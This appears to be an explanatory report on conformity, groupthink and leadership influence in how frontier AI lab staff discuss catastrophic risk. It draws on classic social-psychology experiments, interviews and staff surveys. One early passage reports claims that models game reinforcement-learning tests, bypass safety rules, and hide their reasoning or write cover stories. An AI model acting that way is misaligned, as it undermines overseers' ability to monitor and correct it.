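# Organizational culture, conformity and groupthink in how frontier AI labs discuss risk

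## Frontier labs, their arguments about risk, and how outsiders know about them

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Some lab employees think the technology they are building could kill a great many people, or everyone, and they argue about this with colleagues, with managers and sometimes in public. Psychologists have studied since at least the 1950s how groups change what their members say and think, and a lab with a strong sense of mission and strict confidentiality is an obvious place to look for such effects. The best known is groupthink, Irving Janis's term for when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. But lab employees also work with models that outsiders have never seen, and they may agree because they have looked at the same evidence.

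### The labs and their staff

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts five companies as frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Most of what outsiders know about internal arguments over risk concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Less has emerged from Meta and xAI, but this does not prove that their staff are content.

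Capabilities teams make the models more able, partly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Safety teams look for dangers in the models and try to reduce them. Labs also have product and sales staff, policy staff who deal with governments, and smaller research groups. One such group, described on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, studies how AI affects the people who use it. Job titles are not a reliable guide to who is worried about AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about superintelligence, was a pretraining researcher.

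### What the argument is about

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though each lab defines the threshold differently. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

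Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, explains that a more capable model is also better at gaming the test and may bypass a safety rule if cheating scores higher. Researchers have long relied on reading the model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but Mills's sources inside and around the labs told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story. The worry is that recursive self-improvement would then speed everything up, including whatever has gone wrong. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews.

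Doubts were common even in that group. In sixteen of the interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or the difficulty of telling a good research idea from a bad one. Only two participants dismissed recursive self-improvement outright.

In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic explained why it builds AI despite the risks. Its founders thought that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. People who reason this way expect someone to build powerful AI whatever they do, and want a careful developer to do it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports Coxon's less flattering account, in which researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe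 that a competitor will move faster if they stop. Financial incentives complicate both explanations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was a trillion-dollar public company and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Warnings about danger can also serve as advertising. The more sceptical of Field and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a lab answers to investors, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how powerful its models are.

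### Saying and believing

What employees say about risk can differ from what they believe. An engineer who thinks the danger is overblown may keep quiet because the team's leaders take it seriously, and another who is frightened may talk only about shipping dates. These two have changed, at most, what they say. A third may arrive unconcerned and, after a year of lunches with worried colleagues, sincerely come to share their worry, which is a change in belief.

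*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic demonstration that a group can change what people say. The psychologist Solomon Asch gathered seven to nine male college students in a classroom and told them they would be judging lengths. He showed them one card with a single line and another with three lines, and each student in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, though the wrong lines were off by three quarters of an inch or more. People doing this task in ordinary conditions make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Asch's 123 real subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

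He then varied how many people opposed the subject. Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two, and 31.8 percent against three, and larger majorities made little further difference. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three quarters. If that ally switched to the majority halfway through, subjects went along with the majority about as often as those who had been alone from the start.

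Asch's interviews with participants after the experiment are more useful for thinking about the labs than his percentages. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along even though they suspected that the majority were sheep or had fallen for an optical illusion. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct, but thought it their duty to report what they saw. Participants' answers therefore didn't reliably show what they believed, whether they conformed or dissented.

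*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named two kinds of social influence. Normative influence leads people to conform to others' expectations in order to be accepted. Informational influence leads them to treat what others say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, so Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by giving 101 students a modified version of Asch's task. Each student judged two series of lines, one in view and one from memory, with 24 chances in all to follow a wrong majority.

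In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Students who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions averaged 5.92. Because removing most of the social pressure reduced errors only modestly, Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were also treating the others' answers as information. The experiment separated the two influences only roughly, since many students had not realised that nobody could identify their answers. In another condition, also behind partitions, they promised theatre tickets to the five groups, out of twenty, with the fewest errors, and the average rose to 12.47. Nearly half of these students spoke unprompted of an obligation to the other members, although each wrong answer they copied lowered their group's chance of winning. Students who committed to their own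 judgment, by writing it down and signing it before learning the others', averaged only 2.52 errors face to face.

That third condition most resembles a company. Colleagues in a lab share a mission and often a financial stake, and the experiment suggests that a common goal can raise conformity even when no one is watching or making threats.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found errors in 33 percent of answers, or 25 percent when they paid for accuracy. On political questions, which have no right answer, the conformity rate was 38 percent. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average of 25 percent, so Asch's figure is on the high side. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such work, objects that the usual account leaves out the majority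 of answers, which were independent. That objection is fair, and it also applies to attempts to explain a whole company's outlook by conformity.

The larger difference between the conformity experiments and frontier labs is that nobody can check the risk from a future AI system the way one can check the length of a line on a card. Deutsch and Gerard's students were more easily influenced when they judged the lines from memory than when they could see them. One small experiment that Franzen and Mader review, with 90 participants, found that paying for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. Higher stakes may therefore push people towards the group when they cannot work out the answer themselves. Deferring to others can be sensible when they have better evidence, as a colleague who has spent a month testing an unreleased model does. But if ten people all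 heard a view from that colleague, their agreement adds no further evidence.

In principle, outsiders can tell the two kinds of conformity apart by whether people keep their views after leaving a lab. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally produces lasting changes in private belief, so someone whom colleagues persuaded should keep the view, while someone who only went along to be accepted should soon drop it. Former employees' accounts are therefore valuable, though not straightforward to interpret.

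### Where the evidence comes from

Former employees no longer need a manager's goodwill, so they can speak more freely than people who stayed. But people who resign and then write about it are probably unhappier, or more alarmed, than those who resign quietly or remain. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Coxon wrote in a note that "neither company is acting responsibly". The note is good evidence of Coxon's own view, but it does not show how many colleagues agree.

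Confidentiality also shapes what former employees disclose. Vendrov (2026) is unusually open about this in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, a memoir of October 2022 to May 2023 written mostly from memory. He warns that it leans towards emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing those does not breach the spirit of the agreements he signed. Former employees can describe how a meeting felt much more easily than the test results discussed there, so their accounts will tend to overstate the role of social pressure relative to shared evidence.

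Current employees who speak on the record put their names and jobs behind their words, but they also have reason to stay within what their employer will tolerate. Carlsmith (2025) says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he speaks only for himself, but that he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Nothing suggests that they changed anything, but a writer who expects such readers may choose words differently. Statements that embarrass the employer therefore deserve more weight. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". His statements are about as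 strong as public evidence of sincere belief gets, but they are weaker evidence of how a junior engineer would fare after posting the same thing.

Anonymous sourcing reaches people who would not risk speaking under their own names. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who told her that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. That is a lot of sources for a news story but very few compared with the staff of two large companies, and some of them worked at neither. "Many" also doesn't specify what share of employees held this view. Journalists hear more from discontented employees, since satisfied ones have little reason to contact them. Mills prints the companies' replies, but these only partly correct for this bias because a spokesperson's job is to reassure.

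When a company and its former staff disagree about why they parted, a reader may be unable to tell which side is right. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports such a case. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the handling of their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken policies on sensitive information and were not fired for speaking out, but it gave no further details.

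Open letters are useful because they have a shared text and a list of names that can be counted. The count is a minimum for how many people support the wording, since some who agree will not dare to sign. It can also overstate how strongly the signers are convinced, because people who watch colleagues sign in public face pressure to conform similar to that in Asch's experiments.

Interviewers can ask everyone the same questions and promise anonymity, which makes a study like that of Field and colleagues more systematic than press reports. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of those worked at a frontier lab at the time, too few to represent five companies, and four had done so before. Ten were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, some through a training programme for alignment researchers, a route likely to favour people who already take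 AI risk seriously. One author devised the categories for the answers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the disputes of 2026, and are most useful for the reasons people gave.

Company surveys provide numbers that interviews lack. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with the American public, using samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Anthropic is not a neutral pollster when it asks its own employees about its own product. The main findings also concern capabilities and jobs, so they provide little evidence about fear of catastrophe.

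Even so, the high level of agreement in the survey does little to settle whether Anthropic's staff agree because of conformity. Staff also reported larger time savings from AI: 59 percent said that it cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, and that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. People who work like that have grounds that most of the public lacks for expecting rapid progress, but they also spend their days among colleagues who expect it.

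### Turning points, 2020 to 2026

- December 2020: Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, leaves OpenAI along with several colleagues.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days after most of the staff threaten to quit.
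- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resign, and the company dissolves their team.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former lab employees publish an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI.
- February 2026: Anthropic abandons a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, as The Next Web records.
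- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Hubinger publicly agrees with his warning.
- October 2026: OpenAI fires the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.
- November 2026: Mills reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees think their companies' strongest models unsafe to release.

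## Belief that AGI is near as a shared norm

Many people at frontier labs expect AGI within a few years. A shared belief becomes a norm when colleagues expect it of one another and doubters face some social penalty, even one as small as an awkward conversation. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a norm from a belief that people merely share. New employees learn what their colleagues believe from the mission statement, internal demonstrations and informal conversations, which also give them some evidence of how fast AI is improving.

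### Mission, vocabulary and ritual

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which assumes that AGI will exist. Someone who thinks the idea is a fantasy is unlikely to apply. The company's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but other definitions in the industry are vaguer or odder. A critical essay on the term in Tech Policy Press notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The essay argues that the definitions mostly suit the finances or the mystique of the people who offer them. They also make it easy for two colleagues to agree that AGI is close when one means a capable office assistant and the other means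 a machine more intelligent than any human.

Ritual at OpenAI centred on Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that he led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party, and that staff made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an unaligned AI. According to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), as quoted in Fortune (2025), Sutskever told his scientists in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He treated AGI itself as settled and reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology, so its makers would need protection. He assured the scientists that going into the bunker would be optional.

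Hao's book draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees, so these stories do not depend on one aggrieved source. However, they mostly concern one man at one company. They show that a very senior scientist invited his colleagues to celebrate a forecast, but not what the people chanting thought. Those people may have joined in because they were convinced, because they had been drinking, or out of politeness.

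In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun argued for taking such jokes fairly seriously. Sun, who interviews lab researchers and goes to their parties, thinks memes let people voice things that feel taboo. Her example is the "permanent underclass", the half-joking fear that people who own no part of an AI company will have no economic power once machines do the work. She said few people believe it literally, but young workers had told her it was why they wanted a job at a lab. A friend studying for a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to join a lab, and had picked dissertation topics with that in mind.

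Sun also pointed out that for their first five years the labs aimed their public messages at investors and the researchers they hoped to hire. An executive who cared little about safety might pretend to care, because the best researchers cared about it. Talk of a world-changing technology also impresses customers. After Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023, Tech Policy Press introduced an interview with Hao by calling speculation about a dangerous breakthrough a marketing boost for the company.

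Staff may find their everyday work the most persuasive evidence that AGI is near. Wilmers and colleagues write that AI agents at Anthropic are active in the company's chat channels and schedule meetings. Working among these agents could lead employees to wonder where AI is heading, even without a group chant.

### What lab researchers and academics told interviewers

Field and colleagues provide the most useful comparison between labs and other places where people study AI, in a study that appeared in March 2026. Anecdotes about OpenAI cannot show whether labs in general differ from those places. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each: seven current and four former lab researchers, nine academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), three people working elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

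Seventeen participants described much the same route to automated AI research. A model first becomes very good at coding and speeds up the researchers, then it handles parts of a project alone, and eventually it runs the whole research cycle. They disagreed about what obstacles stand in the way. Most of the lab researchers thought incremental improvement would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having a good research idea from carrying it out, and they often expected having the idea to be harder for AI.

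Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did, and a person's employer predicted their view fairly well, but there were exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. One lab researcher disliked the "all or nothing view" in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day, and expected much more gradual progress.

All the lab participants said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their company encouraged these discussions. One had been impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. Another said that people in the labs have these discussions even if they "are not believers in AGI or something". So the labs appear to have a norm of taking the subject seriously, which is weaker than a norm of agreeing about it. Field and colleagues give no example of a lab employee who suffered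 for expecting AGI to arrive late.

The penalties participants described were in universities. A doctoral student said that anyone there who brings up an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, though this was an outsider's impression. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

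Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and their selection method probably affected the results. They found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on related subjects. Academics who publish on these topics are presumably more interested in them than most of their colleagues, so the true gap between labs and universities may be wider than the interviews suggest. Lab employees who agree to be interviewed about automating research are also likely to discuss it at work. No second reader checked how consistently Field applied his categories. For the charts that place each participant on a scale, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify the transcripts one at a time.

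The four former lab employees provide a small test of whether people keep the lab view after they leave. They held mixed views on how clear the path was, as one would expect if some lab staff merely go along with their colleagues. But four people is a very small sample, doubters may be more likely to leave in the first place, and former employees no longer see the newest models.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

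A much larger set of answers comes from the survey by Sacher and colleagues at Anthropic. In August 2026 they put mostly the same questions to staff and to American adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary on a forum for machine-learning developers. Of the staff who answered, 91 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery to be within AI's reach by 2030, but employees bored by AI forecasts had less reason to respond. The figure for American adults was 39 percent, and most of them are not engineers and do not spend their days with AI agents. A comparison with programmers at banks or hospitals would have shown the effect of working at Anthropic more clearly.

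Anthropic staff were far less united about their own jobs. Just over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The average employee expected AI to take over 75 percent of their working time, compared with 28 percent for the average American worker. But a large minority at Anthropic had more modest expectations. Some of that spread must reflect differences between jobs, since recruiters and programmers do different tasks. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a company in which everyone repeats one forecast.

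Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. When they fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

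On the whole, Anthropic's employees did not exaggerate what AI can do now, although one might expect them to if the company's culture had given them an inflated picture of it. The disagreement appears when people extrapolate. Staff may extrapolate better because they have watched more of the trend and use the tools more intensively. But colleagues' opinions also have the most influence on predictions, because people can't yet check them, just as Deutsch and Gerard's students copied one another more when they could no longer see the lines.

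### The informational cascade

The members of a group can all reach the same wrong conclusion without any pressure to conform. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of "informational cascades", in which people who want only to be right follow other people's earlier choices and disregard their own evidence.

Suppose people must say in turn whether AGI is near or far, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time. Each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

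The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue matches the first answer, they repeat it. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and they toss the coin. Suppose that both have said "near" and the third person's clue points to "far". The first answer certainly reflects a clue and the second probably does, so together they slightly outweigh the third person's clue, and the chance that AGI is near is still about 53 percent. The third person therefore says "near" whatever their clue was, and the fourth person learns nothing new from that answer. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person follows their own clue, as the first did.

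The chance of a wrong herd follows from the first two answers:

- Both are right with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28.
- They differ with probability 0.24, and the process begins again with the next pair.

The herd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent. One person with one clue would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so a thousand people who all agree are barely more reliable than one. If 101 people showed one another their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. Better clues also help, but even when clues are right 80 percent of the time, the herd is still wrong 14 percent of the time. Cascades are also fragile, because the whole herd's choice depends on the first couple of clues. If everyone could see one more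 clue pointing the other way, that would be enough to make the next person rely on their own judgment again.

Several of these assumptions fail inside a lab. Employees hear one another's reasons as well as their conclusions, and they argue about them. New models keep arriving, so employees can revise an answer they gave in 2023. They can also say how confident they are. A colleague who says "probably by 2030, but I'm not sure" reveals much more than one who can only say "near" or "far". These differences should help a lab's staff pool what they know and escape the trap.

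The model also assumes that each clue is independent, which is why 101 people who pool their clues do so well. That assumption fails in a lab, where colleagues look at the same models and often at the same charts. Several of Field and colleagues' participants relied on a measure from the nonprofit METR, which tracks how long a software task an AI can complete. If that trend held, one lab researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". But if the measure is misleading, it misleads everyone who relies on it, and discussing it frankly with each other will not help.

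The model fits the decision to join a lab better than it fits opinions inside one. A doctoral student who sees half the cohort leave for OpenAI or Anthropic observes a yes-or-no choice and may know little about the reasons for it. Some of those who left might have had good evidence about AI, and others might have wanted the salary. The student can easily assume they all left because they believed AGI was near.

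### What insiders have seen

Lab staff may also believe that AGI is near because they have watched AI improve up close. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what the models could do two years earlier, and two years before that. They also remember the arguments at each stage for why progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". This is a respectable reason for the belief, since someone who has seen several confident objections fail should give the next one less weight.

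Events since the interviews have mostly gone the same way. A Chinese professor in the study predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. In October 2026, when AI was still far from running complete research cycles, Wilmers and colleagues described human attention as the bottleneck on what Anthropic's agents could get done. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The professor did not work at a frontier lab, so outsiders could also foresee some of this.

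The track record has its own weakness as evidence, because people choose which failures to remember. Lab researchers recall the sceptics who were wrong about language models, while academics, according to Field and colleagues, recall decades of AI promises that came to nothing. Both memories are accurate, but the recent one is more relevant to current systems, and it favours the labs. Still, those sceptics were wrong about the next step, which does not by itself show when AGI will arrive.

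Outsiders may find this belief harder to check in future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. As labs withhold more, employees may have better evidence for their confidence, but outsiders will be less able to tell whether that confidence comes from the evidence or from the influence of colleagues.

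### Scepticism elsewhere

If people's surroundings partly shape their belief in near AGI, they must also partly shape disbelief. Academic reviewers reward criticism, and an academic who takes up an unfashionable forecast risks ridicule. Sun described something similar among journalists. Her editors almost always ask whether a claim about what AI can do is "just marketing", a habit she attributes to reporters having believed the promises of the cryptocurrency boom. Such suspicion is useful when a company is selling something, but an editor who applies it to every claim will sometimes cut a true one.

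Lab participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. These moves make universities slightly more sceptical on average and labs slightly more convinced, even if nobody changes their mind. Some of the difference in belief between universities and labs therefore reflects what recruits already believed, not necessarily conformity.

Chinese labs are a more interesting comparison because their researchers do similar technical work in a different setting. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of the leading ones in 2026 and described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He found that far fewer researchers there than in America had developed views on the economics or long-term social risks of AI. The Chinese researchers saw their job as building the best model, and his more philosophical questions simply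 confused them. A large share of the core contributors were still students. The professor from China in Field and colleagues' study similarly said that Chinese companies wanted to use AI to make money, and that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away.

Lambert also reports that most Chinese AI developers were obsessed with Claude and that it had changed how they build software, although Anthropic's models are nominally banned in China. They used one of the tools that impress staff in San Francisco, but did not talk about the future in the same way. That counts against the idea that anyone who uses these systems all day will come to sound like an Anthropic employee. But it is far from decisive, because Lambert put the Chinese models some three to nine months behind the American ones, and his hosts had not seen what the American labs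 have not made public.

His hosts' silence is also hard to interpret. Lambert first attributed it to humility, then corrected his article to say that these scientists had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. A reader who said he worked at one of the labs thought Lambert had missed the rivalry between Chinese labs because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. He added that a pure engineering mindset, and power, often overwhelmed broader thinking about society and morality. If he is right, some Chinese researchers do think about these questions but have learned not to raise them, and the contrast with the American labs is partly a difference in norms about what to say aloud.

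### Timing and danger

An employee can be sure that AGI is near but unsure, or quite relaxed, about whether it will be dangerous. Field and colleagues interviewed people who accepted much the same technical story but differed in how much it worried them. One lab researcher thought self-improvement was worse than other AI risks because it would amplify all of them. Another suspected that AI would come to automate its own development and that this would be "not that big of a deal". The second researcher opposed setting limits in advance, arguing that they would look silly later and might block useful progress. Participants were split over such limits, though almost all favoured making the labs' work more transparent.

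Nearly all the lab researchers Sun interviewed in San Francisco, whatever their politics, expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, but their feelings about what would come after varied widely. The most common hope was for a world without disease or drudgery that would justify the disruption. She said it was not unusual for a researcher to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 percent. A few influential people seemed not to mind whether humans stayed in charge, and one told her that he cared more about what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than about what happened to people next year. Motives also differ within a single company. Nolan describes Anthropic in November 2026 as a mixture of effective altruists, who belong to a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe, and employees looking forward to the money from its stock market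 listing.

OpenAI's leaders had built the company around the expectation of AGI, but they drew different conclusions from it. According to Hao and Warzel, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, pressed for more commercial products in 2023, while Sutskever, who had led the chanting, grew more worried that OpenAI was neglecting its duty to make AGI beneficial.

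## How leaders' statements set the range of acceptable views

New employees at a frontier lab soon learn that their colleagues expect AGI. They take longer to learn which conclusions about it are acceptable, and many of their clues come from the company's leaders, who often discuss risk in public. A chief executive can't dictate what employees believe but can make some opinions easy to voice and others awkward.

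### How a leader's view reaches staff

Suppose a chief executive opens a company meeting by saying that a new model is dangerous but that the danger is manageable. Everyone who speaks afterward is responding to that claim. In the cascade model, the earliest answers have the most influence, and this first speaker also controls salaries and has probably seen more test results than most of the employees present. An employee who thought the danger was unmanageable may wonder what the chief executive knows, which is informational influence, or may decide that it is safer not to argue, which is normative influence.

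Leaders also choose which question a meeting addresses. If the question is which safeguards a model needs before its release in March, employees can argue for stronger safeguards or a delay until April. Someone who thinks the company should never release the model has to change the subject to say so.

Over the following months, staff see whom the leader praises and promotes. If an engineer's warning delays a launch and the engineer then gets a bigger team, colleagues will conclude that warnings are welcome. They will conclude the opposite if the engineer ends up on a duller project, even if nobody intended a punishment.

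Leaders also answer dissent in public, where employees can read the reply. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that products had come before safety, Altman agreed on X that the company had a lot more to do. Amodei replied to Jacob Coxon after Coxon resigned in 2026. A gracious reply may encourage others to speak, but it takes little effort, and employees can compare it with what the company does next.

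Leaders sometimes influence what subordinates do without saying anything. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews Paul 't Hart's study of the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. He thought they had shown "anticipatory compliance", doing what they supposed the president wanted. Employees who admire a founder could easily do the same, guessing the founder's wishes from a few old interviews.

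### Experiments with directive leaders

In 1977, Matie Flowers ran the first experiment on Janis's theory of groupthink, which lists a leader who pushes a favoured solution among the causes of bad decisions. *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model Have Failed* describes how Flowers formed 40 groups, each with three students and a leader she had trained, and gave them 30 minutes to settle a personnel problem at an imaginary school. Each student played a role and held some facts that the others lacked. "Closed" leaders stated their preference at the start and stressed the importance of consensus. "Open" leaders withheld their opinion until everyone else had spoken and encouraged discussion of every option. Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made almost no difference, although Janis had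 thought a group's cohesion essential to groupthink.

Carrie Leana repeated the test in 1985 with 208 students, some of whom had worked together on class projects for a semester. The groups had to choose one of six employees to lay off. Directive leaders gave their choice first and urged a quick decision, while participative leaders gave theirs last. Groups under directive leaders again proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice. But when Leana questioned the members individually, those with directive leaders agreed less with their group's decision. The leaders had changed what the groups decided without persuading every member, much as Asch's majorities did. Leana found no sign that directive leaders made members hold back more facts.

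Later studies mostly support this. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Esser mentions a conflicting 1986 study in which Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari found that such leaders discouraged dissent but their groups considered more alternatives. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which builds on a study of 19 Cold War crises, identifies the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership as one of five conditions behind governments' errors in handling information.

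Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, accept that directive leadership is the best supported part of Janis's theory but think the support is partly circular. If a leader discourages a group from exploring alternatives, the group will, almost by definition, explore few of them. They also point out that the experiments had used only students making hypothetical decisions. Those students had nothing to lose by annoying a temporary leader, whereas a lab employee may have years of work and a lot of stock at stake.

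In *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making*, Peterson (1997) separated how strongly leaders argued for a favoured outcome from how firmly they managed the way the group reached its decision. Managing the process strongly predicted how well the group worked and how good its results were. Arguing for an outcome had a smaller and less consistent association with results, and Peterson concluded that earlier advice had exaggerated its dangers. A chief executive who argues forcefully for their opinions may therefore do limited harm if the company has a good procedure for hearing objections. This makes it harder to judge a lab's culture from its leader's essays, because outsiders rarely see that procedure.

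### Field research on speaking up

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied employees of a casual restaurant chain. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and how often they spoke up with suggestions or problems. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Both studies compared openness, in which a manager visibly listens to ideas and acts on them, with transformational leadership, in which a manager inspires people with a vision and asks them to put it ahead of their own interests.

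In the first survey, employees spoke up more under both open and inspiring managers. In the second study, after Detert and Burris controlled for how much each person already spoke up, only openness was still associated with speaking up. Employees of open managers felt safer speaking up, which accounted for the association. Detert and Burris thought that some inspiring behaviour could feel "both empowering and confining". AI leaders write long essays about the future of humanity, and an employee may love the mission but still not know whether anyone wants to hear criticism of the latest plan.

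The effects were modest. Leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the differences in how much employees spoke up in the first study and 2 percent in the second. The first study also relied entirely on employees' own reports, so a cheerful employee might have rated both the manager and themselves highly. Detert and Burris suspected that openness would matter more in jobs that are harder to leave, since waiters can easily take their skills to another restaurant. AI researchers can also find another job quickly, but some would have to give up stock or a job at the one company they trust to be careful.

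Open managers had the most effect on the shift managers they rated as the best performers. If labs work the same way, a leader's invitation to disagree will have the most effect on top researchers, who were probably already the least afraid to disagree.

Most lab employees rarely speak to the chief executive, but this distance may not reduce a leader's influence much. In interviews for *Speaking up to higher-ups*, James Detert and Linda Treviño found that when employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. A sympathetic team manager at a lab may not be able to reassure an employee who was discouraged by the founder's latest post.

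### What the leaders have said

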